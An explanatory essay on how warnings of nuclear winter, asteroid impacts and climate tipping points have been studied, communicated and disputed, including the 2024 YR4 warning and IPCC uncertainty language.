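In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, another American weapons laboratory, found that an Indian–Pakistani war would not cause a nuclear winter. They used the same war scenario and climate model as a 2014 study by Michael Mills and colleagues, which had found a cooling of 1.1 °C in the first year and 1.6 °C at its worst. The results differed because Reisner's team simulated a burning city in detail instead of assuming how high the smoke would rise, and most of the soot in their simulation stayed low enough for rain to remove it.

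Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen objected that this fire was not typical of dense South Asian cities, which might have more to burn and be more likely to produce a firestorm. Other researchers later found that the Los Alamos simulation left out the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses in a rising plume, which can determine whether smoke reaches the stratosphere. The omission weakens the reassuring result considerably, but it doesn't show that Indian and Pakistani cities would produce firestorms.

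A team at Lawrence Livermore ran its own study in 2020. The simulated smoke rose higher than in earlier studies and cooled the climate more than in Reisner's study, but the effects ended sooner than Mills had predicted. The US agency responsible for nuclear weapons funded both laboratories' work, so their funding source cannot explain why they disagreed.

Government agencies paid for much of the nuclear winter research in the 1980s, but foundations and groups opposed to nuclear weapons have paid for much of it since. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, helped fund the famine estimates. This change in funding is a good reason for governments to pay for independent checks.

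### The National Academies and the United Nations

Congress ordered such a check in 2020, and the National Academies published the results in June 2025. The Academies' committee reviewed existing research, partly with access to classified information, but ran no models of its own and did not predict how severe the effects of any particular war would be. It also excluded radioactive fallout.

The committee thought many earlier studies had used too many weapons. Some assumed wars with tens of thousands of powerful warheads, far more than countries now have, or assumed that a country would fire its whole arsenal, when about half was more likely. The committee proposed four new scenarios with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. It found large gaps in knowledge about what modern cities contain, how rubble burns and how much soot rain would remove. Historical fires may be poor guides to modern ones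 because building materials and fire safety have changed.

Its main recommendation was to have several groups run the same scenarios through different models and compare the results, as climate scientists already do for global warming. This would show which disagreements come from the models and which from assumptions about the fires. But the committee did not say which of its many recommendations to carry out first.

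Scientists broadly agree that enough soot in the stratosphere would block sunlight, cool the land and reduce harvests far from the war. They disagree about how much soot a realistic war would put there, how long it would stay and how many people would starve. Few would now defend Sagan's warhead threshold, and the lower estimates of cooling do not support his warning of extinction, though in the largest scenarios most of the world's population would still be at risk.

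The United Nations is preparing another assessment. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted to set up a panel of 21 scientists to study the effects of nuclear war and report in 2027. France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against. Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), from a long-running organisation of scientists concerned with disarmament, described the panel's work as ongoing in November 2026.

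### Did it change arms policy?

Some of the scientists involved think the idea of nuclear winter helped reduce the danger of war. In *Environmental consequences of nuclear war*, published in Physics Today, Toon, Robock and Turco credit both Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev with recognising the environmental damage a war could do. Gorbachev said in 2000 that knowing about it had been "a great stimulus" to act. His testimony deserves some weight, but he gave it long afterwards, and he also had economic and political reasons to reduce his arsenal.

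Scouras and colleagues found no definitive evidence that nuclear winter had a significant effect on the arms cuts of the late 1980s. A document from the period showing that officials changed the number of weapons or their targets because of nuclear winter would be stronger evidence. The Pentagon reported to Congress on nuclear winter in 1985 and concluded that it strengthened the existing policy of deterring war. The political scientist Leon Goure told Congress that he saw no public sign that the theory had affected Soviet military doctrine or civil defence, even though Soviet officials were citing it in their arguments for arms control.

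Governments have nonetheless treated the claim as a reason for research. In the 1980s Congress held hearings and called for joint studies with the Soviet Union, and it later ordered the National Academies' review. But support has been intermittent. Toon complained in *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), CISAC's announcement of an October 2026 lecture, that no federal agency had developed the research programme the Academies recommended.

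Doubts about the science may not be the only reason governments say little about nuclear winter. Scouras and colleagues point out that if the United States publicised the danger, its enemies might conclude that it was too afraid of nuclear winter to use its weapons. A government could therefore take the science seriously and still stay quiet.

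## How did asteroid impacts go from a joke to a government programme?

Sagan's warning of nuclear winter reached millions of people at once and lost much of its standing within three years. Warnings about asteroids had nearly the opposite history. Astronomers described the danger in print in the 1940s, but few people took notice for half a century. NASA now has an office that looks for dangerous asteroids, and in January 2025 an international network used its formal warning procedure for the first time.

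### The giggle factor

Don Yeomans ran NASA's programme on near-Earth objects, the asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to the Earth. He recalled that in the early 1990s anyone who called these objects dangerous faced "the giggle factor". People would laugh and ask "when was the last time?", according to an interview quoted in The Dish's *From Amnesia To Armageddon* (2013).

The last impact to do serious damage was in 1908, when an asteroid or comet exploded over Tunguska, a nearly empty part of Siberia, and killed a couple of people at most. But asking when a disaster last happened is a poor way to judge a rare danger, because if it happens once in 100,000 years, there may be no record of the last time.

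In *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard*, the planetary scientist Clark Chapman (1998) recounts that columnists made fun of Vice President Dan Quayle for expressing concern about impacts in a speech to aerospace engineers. He also writes that in 1988 he and his colleague David Morrison submitted a paper to a conference about mass extinctions, on the present danger from impacts. The organisers rejected it at first, partly because they feared it would distort a rational discussion of the dinosaurs. After an appeal, they allowed a poster but no talk.

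*Science* later rejected a longer paper by the two men without sending it to reviewers, and *Nature* published it in 1994. Chapman never got a satisfactory explanation from *Science*. Ridicule may have played a part, but leading journals reject most papers without review, so this rejection is weaker evidence of ridicule than the reasons the conference organisers gave.

### What killed the dinosaurs

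In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and two colleagues reported that a thin layer of clay at Gubbio in Italy contained far more iridium than they expected. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust but more common in asteroids. The clay dated from when the dinosaurs disappeared, about 66 million years ago. The team estimated from the amount of iridium that an asteroid about 10 kilometres wide had hit the Earth, and proposed that it had caused the mass extinction.

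Many palaeontologists resisted the Alvarez theory, and nobody had identified a crater of the right age. Geologists looking for oil had noticed a buried circular structure in Yucatán, Mexico, in the 1950s. A few people suggested in the early 1980s that it was an impact crater, but most geologists recognised its importance only after a 1991 paper by Alan Hildebrand and colleagues. The discovery greatly strengthened the theory, which had implied that such a crater should exist, but the theory still took about 30 years to approach consensus, according to Gizmodo.

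The crater showed that an impact could devastate life on Earth, but scientists needed more than one crater to work out how often impacts happen. They used the Moon, where craters survive for billions of years. They could date a surface from the rocks Apollo astronauts had brought back, count its craters and calculate a rate.

Chapman and Morrison's 1994 paper used such rates to estimate the risk from impacts. By Chapman's account, an object more than a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once every 100,000 years, or a 1 in 1,000 chance per century. One large enough to threaten civilisation hits every few hundred thousand years. He averaged the deaths over time and got hundreds a year worldwide, similar to the toll from some familiar natural disasters. For example, an impact that killed 500 million people once in a million years would average 500 deaths a year.

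This comparison gave officials a reason to treat impacts like other hazards they already paid to study. But the average is unusual, because impacts kill no one in almost every year and could kill an enormous number of people in one. Chapman didn't think the average settled how much to spend. He supported a larger search for asteroids, opposed building defences in advance, and thought many other dangers, such as disease and war, deserved more urgent attention.

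### Congress, Jupiter and the search

Politicians became interested in asteroid impacts before most scientists had written anything about them. In September 1990 a House committee told NASA to study how to find dangerous asteroids and how to deflect them. The first peer-reviewed technical article Chapman knew of on the present danger from impacts appeared two years later.

A NASA committee under Morrison proposed six new telescopes, which would cost $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run. NASA printed very few copies of the committee's report and issued no press release. Chapman blamed this partly on the giggle factor, but the official in charge, Wesley Huntress, also thought the search would compete with basic research for money.

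In July 1994, fragments of comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 crashed into Jupiter. Gene and Carolyn Shoemaker and David Levy had discovered the comet the year before, so astronomers had time to point their telescopes at the planet. The impacts left dark marks as large as the Earth, which amateurs could see from their gardens. The event made it easier for people to imagine an impact, though it hardly changed the estimate of the risk, because Jupiter is hit at least a thousand times more often than the Earth.

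Before the last fragment of comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 had hit Jupiter, Congress asked NASA for a plan to find the most dangerous asteroids. In 1995, Gene Shoemaker's committee delivered a ten-year plan that would cost about $60 million. NASA sent it to Congress but recommended not starting it because of the cost, and Congress held no hearings on it. *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program* (Landis, Johnson and Fast) dates the search programme's start to the aftermath of the comet, but the programme's budget stayed at about $1.5 million a year.

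In May 1998, after a false alarm had made headlines, members of a House subcommittee criticised NASA for neglecting the danger. NASA's Carl Pilcher promised them that the agency would find 90 per cent of near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre within about a decade. According to the National Academies' *Future Research Activities*, astronomers had found about 9 per cent of near-Earth objects of that size by April 1998. Scientific American put the figure at 80 to 85 per cent in 2009, and NASA announced in 2011 that it had passed 90 per cent.

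Part of this progress came from a lower estimate of the total. The 260 or so large objects known in 1998 were 9 per cent of an estimated 2,900. Astronomers later thought there were fewer than 1,000, so more than a quarter had already been found when the search began. The search was still a success, and Yeomans said in Scientific American's *Asteroid Hunter Gives an Update on the Threat of Near-Earth Objects* that no asteroid or comet large enough to "threaten life as we know it" would arrive in the next 100 years. His claim was better supported for asteroids than for comets, because some comets come from the outer solar system with little warning.

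In 2005 Congress set a harder goal, to find 90 per cent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020. NASA missed the deadline, and by 2025 astronomers had found fewer than half of an estimated 25,000. These objects are fainter and far more numerous than larger ones. NEO Surveyor, a space telescope designed to find them by their heat, was due to launch no earlier than September 2027.

### The 1997 XF11 false alarm

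On 11 March 1998 Brian Marsden announced that an asteroid about a mile wide, 1997 XF11, would pass very close to the Earth in October 2028. Marsden ran the International Astronomical Union's clearing house for asteroid observations, so journalists treated his word as official. He estimated that the asteroid would most likely miss by 46,000 kilometres, but told the press that a collision was "not entirely out of the question".

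Marsden gave no probability, but other astronomers quickly worked one out. They divided the area of the Earth's disc by the area of a circle representing the uncertainty about the asteroid's position, and got at least 1 in 1,000. But the asteroid's possible positions formed a strip more than 1,000 times as long as it was wide, not a circle, and the whole strip missed the Earth. Yeomans and Paul Chodas, at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calculated this within hours and told colleagues that the chance of an impact was zero.

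Marsden did not withdraw his warning that night. The next day Eleanor Helin found the asteroid on photographs from 1990, and the longer record of observations showed that it would miss Earth by nearly a million kilometres. The *New York Post* ran the headline "Kiss Your Asteroid Goodbye!"

Chapman (1999) pointed out in *The Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* that the observations from before March were already enough to rule out a collision in 2028, although many journalists credited the old photographs. He thought Marsden should have checked with colleagues before announcing anything, since the possible collision was 30 years away.

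Marsden answered that he had wanted observers to look for more data. He later showed that, without the 1990 photographs, the asteroid had about a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing through a "keyhole", a small region near the Earth where gravity would bend its path towards a collision in a later year. Chodas agreed with that figure. But Marsden calculated it months after the announcement, so it can't have been his reason for making the announcement. Yeomans had been hasty too. A fault in a plotting program had turned the strip the wrong way in his team's diagram. This didn't affect the result, but it was a reason to wait before telling everyone that the chance of a collision was "zero".

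Afterwards Marsden released more observations sooner, and other groups began to calculate future approaches routinely. NASA suggested that astronomers give its officials about 24 hours' notice before making a prediction public, and some commentators objected to the secrecy.

Marsden had caused a scare by publishing too soon, but a case in 1999 showed that publishing quietly could also draw criticism. Andrea Milani of the University of Pisa calculated that the asteroid 1999 AN10 had roughly a one in a billion chance of hitting the Earth several decades later. He sent his paper to colleagues for review, then put it on his website without publicity. Benny Peiser, who ran an internet newsletter, found it there and accused astronomers of a cover-up.

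At a meeting in Turin that June, Milani showed a slide covered with a sheet of paper and said it described another asteroid that might hit the Earth. He asked the astronomers to agree on rules for announcing such results, and promised to follow them. By the last day they had drafted some, and he uncovered the slide. The asteroid, 1998 OX4, was so small and so unlikely to hit that the rules didn't require special review.

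### A scale for the public

The Turin meeting also endorsed the Torino scale, which Richard Binzel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had designed for the public. It uses the probability and energy of a possible impact to rate the danger in whole numbers from 0 (no significant danger) to 10 (certain global catastrophe). A rating can be wrong if the probability was miscalculated. On an earlier five-point version, Binzel had rated 1997 XF11 at 3.5 because he used the mistaken probability of 1 in 1,000.

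The scale did not end the scares. In September 2003, after a week of observations, astronomers could not rule out a collision with the asteroid 2003 QQ47, and one headline read "Armageddon set for March 21, 2014". *Near Earth, but far out* (Kaplinsky, 2003) accused a government body of turning a distant rock into a global threat. The Space Review's *Asteroids are probably a threat. Maybe?* observed that astronomers issued a warning almost every year and revised it shortly afterwards.

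The scale's wording was part of the problem. A rating of 1 originally meant an event "meriting careful monitoring", though such ratings are fairly common and nearly always fall to 0. *Impact risk scale revised* (Adler, 2005) reports that astronomers rewrote the scale to inform people without alarming them needlessly. A rating of 1 now means "normal", and ratings of 2 to 4 merit "attention by astronomers" instead of "concern".

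### Working the Palermo scale

The Torino scale doesn't take account of how soon an impact might happen, and its whole numbers make very different cases look alike. For specialists, Chesley, Chodas and colleagues (2002), in *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts*, proposed the Palermo scale, which compares a particular asteroid with the background risk from all asteroids and comets:

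P = log10(p ÷ (f × T)), where f = 0.03 × E^(−0.8)

Here *p* is the probability of the impact, *T* is the number of years until it would happen, and *E* is its energy in megatons of TNT. The background rate, *f*, is the expected number of impacts per year with at least that much energy, which Chesley and colleagues fitted to Chapman and Morrison's estimates. A value of 0 means the impact is as likely as a random impact of at least the same energy over the same period. A value of +1 means it is ten times as likely, and −1 means it is a tenth as likely. Asteroids with values between −2 and 0 merit careful monitoring.

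The asteroid 2024 YR4 is a good example. On 18 February 2025 NASA gave it a 3.1 per cent chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032, which was 7.84 years away. *Observation Timelines for the Potential Lunar Impact of Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2026) estimated that it would release about 6.5 megatons if it hit the Moon. Using that energy gives:

f = 0.03 × 6.5^(−0.8) ≈ 0.0067 a year

f × T ≈ 0.0067 × 7.84 ≈ 0.053

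P = log10(0.031 ÷ 0.053) ≈ −0.23

The Earth's stronger gravity would have made the asteroid arrive faster and release more energy, but even 10 megatons gives a value of only −0.08. By this measure, the most alarming asteroid in 20 years was slightly less likely to hit than some other object at least as large, and nobody has found most objects of that size.

The score depends on the background rate of impacts. The formula implies an impact of at least 6.5 megatons about every 150 years. Such impacts are several times rarer according to later estimates, which are based partly on satellite records of meteors exploding in the atmosphere. If the rate were a fifth of what the formula implies, the score for 2024 YR4 would be about +0.47.

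An asteroid's size also affects its rating. In December 2004 the asteroid Apophis briefly had a 2.7 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2029. It is about 375 metres wide, so an impact would release roughly 1,300 megatons. The formula gives about +1.1 for Apophis, although its impact was less likely than that of 2024 YR4 and many more years off. Apophis also reached 4 on the Torino scale, while 2024 YR4 reached 3.

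### How agencies raised and withdrew a warning

A telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, and monitoring centres in Europe and the United States soon listed a possible impact in 2032. When the probability passed 1 per cent, the International Asteroid Warning Network, which coordinates observatories, sent its first formal warning to the United Nations' space office. Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026) noted that the warning procedure had existed unused for more than a decade.

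| Date | Chance of hitting the Earth | Announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2025 | Above 1% | Torino rating rises to 3 |
| 29 January 2025 | Above 1% | Network issues its first warning |
| 18 February 2025 | 3.1% (NASA), 2.8% (ESA) | Highest figures |
| 19 February 2025 | 1.5% (NASA) | First large fall |
| 20 February 2025 | 0.28% (NASA) | Further fall |
| Late February 2025 | 0.004% (NASA) | No significant threat for the next century |

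The probability of impact rose before it fell. The European Space Agency said at the time that it expected such a rise (ESA, 2025), although it may look like indecision. Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross a line 100 times as long as the Earth is wide, and that the Earth lies somewhere on that line. If the asteroid is equally likely to cross at any point, the chance of a hit is 1 per cent. If better observations shorten the line to 33 Earth-widths and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3 per cent. If further observations shorten the line so that it no longer includes the Earth, the chance drops almost to zero.

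*Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) describes how observers made the measurements that showed the asteroid was not a danger. The asteroid was fading quickly, and a full moon stopped observations for about a week in February. When they resumed, only large telescopes could detect it. The network shared observers' schedules so that they didn't waste scarce telescope time on the same measurements, but it kept some overlap so that nobody had to rely on one observatory.

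NASA published each revision of the impact probability and said from the 2.3 per cent stage that it might fall to nothing or keep rising (*Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat*, 2025). Unlike Marsden's warning, this one rested on independent calculations by several groups, and 3.1 per cent was a reasonable estimate from the data available that day.

The asteroid 2024 YR4, about 60 metres wide, still had a chance of hitting the Moon, which rose to 4.3 per cent. The James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid again in February 2026, and Scientific American's *Notorious asteroid 2024 YR4 won't crash into the moon after all* reported that it would miss the Moon by 21,200 kilometres. It now poses no threat to the Earth or the Moon in 2032.

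### Weapons scientists and war stories

Felicity Mellor, who studies how scientists communicate, gave a more sceptical history of the field in *Colliding Worlds* (2007). She argued that a small group of astronomers had promoted asteroids as a threat to civilisation and had repeatedly met weapons scientists from Reagan's missile-shield programme. In her view, stories in which technology saves the world need a weapon at the end, and these stories drew astronomers towards military solutions even though many of them disliked weapons in space. She argued that asteroid research in turn helped make such weapons seem legitimate.

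Much of the record supports her. NASA's search committee took the name "Spaceguard" from a novel by Arthur C. Clarke. Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb and an advocate of the missile shield, wanted to practise by deflecting an asteroid with a nuclear explosion. By mid-1998, a telescope programme backed by the Air Force was making more than half of the world's discoveries of near-Earth objects. Some civilian astronomers defended Marsden's false alarm, arguing that publicity might increase their funding.

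Chapman's history, written nine years before Mellor's paper, suggests that the weapons scientists also harmed the field. At a 1992 workshop at Los Alamos, many of them proposed using missile-defence technology against very small asteroids, because a colleague of Teller's had exaggerated their danger. Astronomers objected, and Chapman refused to put his name on the report. The organisers had kept journalists out, which made the journalists more suspicious, and critics wrote that Cold War scientists were looking for a new enemy. NASA kept its distance from the subject partly for this reason.

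These accounts are compatible. The military could give the field telescopes and political allies while damaging its credibility with journalists and NASA. Mellor's argument is about how people described the threat and what they wanted to do about it, so it doesn't undermine the estimates of how often impacts happen, which come from craters and counts of asteroids.

Carl Sagan raised a related objection in the 1990s. Anyone who could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it, and he thought a madman with this technology might be more dangerous than the asteroids. Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* argues that an asteroid would make a poor weapon for most purposes. An attacker might have to wait years for a suitable one and other countries could watch it coming, while a state with nuclear missiles can strike within an hour. These drawbacks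 make deliberate use unlikely, but Sagan was worried about people who don't choose weapons rationally.

### Chelyabinsk and DART

On 15 February 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk with an energy of about half a megaton. The blast broke windows across the city and injured about 1,500 people, many of whom had gone to the window to see what the flash was. Siegel (2020) observes in *Media Meteora* that nobody had seen the asteroid coming. Dashboard cameras and phones recorded it, and people have watched and studied the recordings ever since.

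The Chelyabinsk explosion gave Yeomans's laughing listeners a recent answer to their question. It also showed that astronomers had underestimated the danger from small asteroids. Chapman had written in 1998 that the ones the weapons scientists worried about would burn up without endangering anyone on the ground. The explosion revealed much less about the large impacts that could threaten civilisation, for which the evidence still came from craters and surveys. It did more to raise the standing of asteroid impacts as a policy issue. *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research*, by Conway, Yeomans and Rosenburg, connects it with NASA's decision in 2016 to take on planetary defence as a formal responsibility.

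A warning is more useful if someone can act on it. On 26 September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide that orbits a larger one. The Space Review's *A History of Near-Earth Objects Research* (2022) explained beforehand that the impact should change how long Dimorphos took to complete an orbit. NASA had defined success as a change of at least 73 seconds. The impact shortened the orbit by about 33 minutes, because debris flying off the surface added to the push.

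A small push can be enough to make an asteroid miss the Earth if the push comes early. If an asteroid's speed changes by one centimetre per second, after ten years it will be more than 3,000 kilometres, or about half the Earth's radius, from where it would otherwise have been. This is before counting the effect of its orbit, which magnifies the difference.

DART worked without a nuclear explosion, which weakens the case for the weapons Teller wanted. Open Forum's *Planet wars*, however, questioned whether people should develop the ability to redirect asteroids at all. The test involved one small, harmless asteroid, and a spacecraft of DART's size could not deflect an object several kilometres wide at short notice. But astronomers no longer have to rely on calculations alone when they tell a government that it could prevent an impact by an asteroid like Dimorphos.

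## Why are climate tipping points both accepted science and called alarmist?

Scientists who warn of climate tipping points can rarely name even the decade when one would be crossed. Their best-known estimate of how much global warming would shut down the Atlantic Ocean's main circulation ranges from 1.4 to 8°C. Yet government-commissioned scientific assessments discuss tipping points at length. Opponents of climate policy call the subject alarmist, and some climate researchers also dislike how their colleagues talk about it.

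A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a change sustains itself. An ice sheet can have one because melting lowers its surface into warmer air, where it melts faster. Past a certain point, the ice may keep shrinking even if the climate stops warming.

### How the Atlantic circulation could shut down

The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) is a system of currents that carries warm, salty water north near the surface. In the far north the water loses heat to the air, becomes denser, sinks and returns south at depth. The heat it brings helps keep northern Europe mild.

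Salt makes water denser, so the salt arriving from the south helps northern water sink, and the sinking keeps the currents moving. If the AMOC weakens, it carries less salt north. The northern water then becomes fresher and lighter, less of it sinks, and the AMOC weakens further.

In 1961 the American oceanographer Henry Stommel showed with a very simple model that this feedback could produce a threshold. In a stripped-down version, *q* is the strength of the circulation and *q*₀ is the strength it would have if no fresh water entered the northern Atlantic. *F* is the rate at which fresh water enters, and *S* is how much less salty the north is than the south. A fresher north slows the circulation, so *q* = *q*₀ − *cS*, where *c* is a constant. In a steady state, the circulation removes fresh water as fast as it arrives, so *F* = *qS* in suitable units. Combining the two equations gives:

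*q* = ½*q*₀ × (1 + √(1 − *F*/*L*)), where *L* = *q*₀² ÷ 4*c*

If *F* is half of *L*, the circulation keeps 85 per cent of its full strength. It keeps 75 per cent when *F* is three-quarters of *L*, and 50 per cent when *F* reaches *L*. With any more fresh water the equation has no solution, so the circulation collapses instead of settling at a slightly weaker level. Measurements taken well before that point would show only a modest decline.

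In modern climate models, warming starts the process. Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks (2026), in *Is AMOC collapse too unstable in climate models?*, explain that changes in surface heat are at least ten times as important as changes in fresh water, even counting meltwater from Greenland. Warmer surface water is lighter, so it no longer mixes deep into the ocean in winter. In models where the AMOC shuts down, the mixed layer shrinks from about 1,000 metres to less than 200 within 20 to 30 years. The supply of dense water to the deep ocean then runs out, and the deep circulation stops over 50 to 100 years. The salt feedback speeds this up, and so does the loss of mixing, which keeps salty water below from reaching the surface.

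### Estimates from 2008 to 2025

The idea of abrupt climate change is older than the phrase "tipping point". According to *Tipping points and cascading transitions*, a 2026 review, the idea dates to the 1970s, and ice and sediment records showed that the climate had often changed abruptly. The geochemist Wallace Broecker proposed that disturbances to the AMOC could cause such changes.

The phrase "tipping point" came from studies of racial segregation in American neighbourhoods, and Malcolm Gladwell's bestseller *The Tipping Point* made it popular in 2000. According to *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues, 2025), climate scientists, beginning with James Hansen in a 2005 lecture, adopted it partly to create urgency about cutting emissions.

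Lenton, Held and colleagues (2008), in *Tipping elements in the Earth's climate system*, defined a tipping point mathematically, reviewed the literature and asked experts to help rank parts of the climate by their sensitivity to warming. Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues (2022), in *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points*, revised the list using models, observations and evidence about past climates.

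| Part of the climate system | Threshold in 2008 | Best estimate in 2022 | Range in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet | 1–2°C | 1.5°C | 0.8–3°C |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 3–5°C | 1.5°C | 1–3°C |
| Amazon rainforest | 3–4°C | 3.5°C | 2–6°C |
| AMOC | 3–5°C | 4°C | 1.4–8°C |
| Tropical coral reefs | Not listed | 1.5°C | 1–2°C |

Not all the revisions between 2008 and 2022 have made the picture more frightening. The 2008 figures measure warming from the 1980 to 1999 climate and the 2022 figures measure it from before industrialisation, so comparing them means adding about half a degree to the 2008 figures. After that correction, the estimated threshold for West Antarctica has fallen by more than half. The best estimate for the AMOC has hardly changed, though its range has widened. The 2008 list also included Arctic summer sea ice, which most scientists no longer consider a tipping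 point because it shrinks roughly in proportion to warming.

Future Earth's *Risk of passing multiple climate tipping points escalates above 1.5°C global warming* announced the 2022 study by warning that the world was already at risk of passing five tipping points. According to the National Oceanography Centre's *Global Tipping Points Report 2025* (2025), more than 160 scientists at 87 institutions contributed to the Global Tipping Points Report three years later, and they concluded that the world had reached its first tipping point, the widespread death of warm-water coral reefs. ScienceAlert reported that they put the threshold at about 1.2°C of warming, which the world had already passed.

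Coral reefs are a difficult first example. Damage to them can sustain itself, because seaweed can take over a dead reef and stop new coral from settling. But reefs differ in how much heat they tolerate, and a single global figure doesn't show those differences. Peter Mumby, a reef scientist at the University of Queensland, agreed that reefs were declining but told *The Guardian* that some might adapt and survive 2°C of warming.

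*Uneven attention to climate tipping points*, a 2026 survey, counted 20,736 records about 14 of the systems on these lists. Relatively few dealt explicitly with abrupt or irreversible change, so scientists know less about tipping itself than the size of the literature suggests.

### How the IPCC puts doubt into words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses published research for the world's governments but does no research of its own. For its 2021 report on the physical climate, 234 scientists from 66 countries drew on more than 14,000 publications and addressed about 78,000 review comments from experts and governments. Government delegates then approved the summary line by line. This process makes the approved claims hard for any of those governments to dismiss later, though the need for agreement may also favour cautious wording.

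The IPCC gives some ordinary words fixed meanings. "Very likely" means a probability of at least 90 per cent, "likely" at least 66 per cent, "unlikely" at most 33 per cent and "very unlikely" at most 10 per cent. It states confidence separately, from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how far scientists agree. For example, a person can have very high confidence that a coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, but low confidence in any estimate of the probability that an ocean current will collapse.

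In 2007 and 2013, the IPCC judged a collapse of the AMOC this century "very unlikely". According to a summary by SMHI (2026), Sweden's weather service, the IPCC's 2021 report found that the AMOC would "very likely" slow down, and expressed only "medium confidence" that it would not collapse abruptly before 2100. This wording is less reassuring, but it rates the quality of the evidence instead of giving a low probability, and does not mean that the IPCC thought a collapse had become more probable. The IPCC also became less sure that the AMOC had already weakened. In a 2019 report it expressed medium confidence in a past decline, but in 2021 it expressed low confidence in estimates of how the AMOC had changed over the twentieth century.

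The trend is clearer for tipping points as a whole. The IPCC has listed "large-scale discontinuities" among its reasons for concern since 2001, and *Remotely sensing potential climate change tipping points across scales* notes that it has repeatedly raised its estimate of their likelihood. In a 2019 article in *Nature*, Lenton and colleagues wrote that the IPCC first considered them likely only above 5°C of warming, but its newer reports suggested a danger between 1 and 2°C.

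The 2021 report also covered "low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes". It projected that seas would rise by up to about a metre by 2100 with very high emissions, but it did not rule out nearly 2 metres, because ice sheets are so poorly understood. Someone designing a flood barrier can use the higher figure without treating it as a forecast. Kopp and colleagues object to the term "low-likelihood" because the IPCC also uses it for outcomes whose probability nobody knows. They prefer "unknown-likelihood".

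### "Alarmism" and the abandoned scenario

Opponents of climate policy rarely discuss such distinctions. *Watts Up With That?*, a website that has long disputed mainstream climate science, published two typical essays in June 2026. *The Climate Scam Is Acknowledged* called for an accounting of the harm that "climate hysteria" had done to Americans. *Climate Alarmism's Reset And The Policy Reckoning It Demands* urged developing countries to speed up the use of fossil fuels where it makes economic sense.

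For years, the highest scenario climate modellers used was RCP8.5, in which emissions rise steeply throughout the century. Cockerill (2026) reported in *Scientists Rule Out a Worst-Case Climate Scenario* that scientists have now dropped it as "implausible". President Trump responded in May by writing that experts had admitted their projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" According to *Trump Misrepresents Climate Change Scenarios* (Yandell, 2026), the revision was scheduled and partly reflected progress in moving away from fossil fuels. After climate talks failed in November, Trump claimed that a UN climate group had "debunked, withdrawn, and taken down" earlier science. Yandell (2026) explained in *Trump Incorrectly Claims ‘Extreme’ Climate Science Was ‘Debunked’* that this was also false, and that the scientists who proposed the new scenarios were not the UN group.

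The critics have a point. Many researchers and journalists presented RCP8.5 as "business as usual", which the climate scientists Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters called misleading in 2020. Studies that used only RCP8.5 made severe outcomes look more probable than they were.

But an emissions scenario is a guess about what people will do, while a tipping point is a property of ice, forests or oceans. If emissions rise more slowly, the world will reach a given temperature later or perhaps never, but the ice will respond to that temperature in the same way. Some findings about tipping points also never depended on RCP8.5. Drijfhout and Sanchez-Franks report that when modellers extended their simulations to 2300, the deep circulation of the AMOC shut down in every model under the highest-emissions scenario and in at least one model under every other scenario. Only the finding for the highest emissions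 now matters much less.

The Trump administration has proposed removing most references to the highest scenarios from the official assessment of how climate change affects the United States. The climate scientist Dessler (2026) called this a serious mistake in *The Worst Case Is Still on the Table*. An assessment can label a scenario improbable without deleting the research on it. Very high warming could also still follow from moderate emissions if the climate is more sensitive than expected.

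### Catastrophe as a way of talking

Some critics of catastrophe language accept that people are warming the planet. Mike Hulme, then director of the Tyndall Centre, a British climate research institute, wrote for the BBC in 2006 that "the language of catastrophe is not the language of science". He thought the IPCC's projections were serious enough without it, and that campaigners were trying to frighten people into changing their behaviour. In his 2023 book *Climate Change Isn't Everything*, he argued that constant deadlines and a habit of blaming the climate for every social problem push aside other goals, such as reducing poverty.

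Hulme is right that physics alone can't determine what counts as a catastrophe, since that depends on what people value and how well they can adapt. But that isn't a reason for scientists to avoid the subject, because if the AMOC collapsed and harvests failed, people would go hungry whatever the event was called.

Kopp and colleagues argue that the phrase "tipping point" lumps together things that behave very differently. Ice sheets may melt irreversibly but take centuries to do it, and other researchers have applied the phrase to electric cars, migration and food waste. The phrase also implies an exact threshold where there may be none. In at least one climate model, the AMOC collapses in some simulations and survives in others with identical emissions.

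They also worry that people confuse tipping points with the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C. Governments negotiated that figure, and the 2022 study, despite its title, found no special physical danger at 1.5°C. But surveys in 2017 found that participants in climate negotiations often confused the two. If people expect a catastrophe at 1.5°C and none comes, they may trust scientists less, much as people trust tornado warnings less after false alarms.

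According to a summary by Kopp's own institute, the Rutgers Climate and Energy Institute, the group found no evidence that the "apocalyptic tone" of the phrase drives action. There is little evidence that it prevents action either. In one experiment the group cites, people who read about tipping points and people who read about gradual change did not differ significantly in how controllable they thought climate change was. That result supports neither the scientists who hoped the phrase would create urgency nor the critics who fear it creates despair. Kopp and colleagues present their claims about fear and "doomism" as hypotheses for researchers to test.

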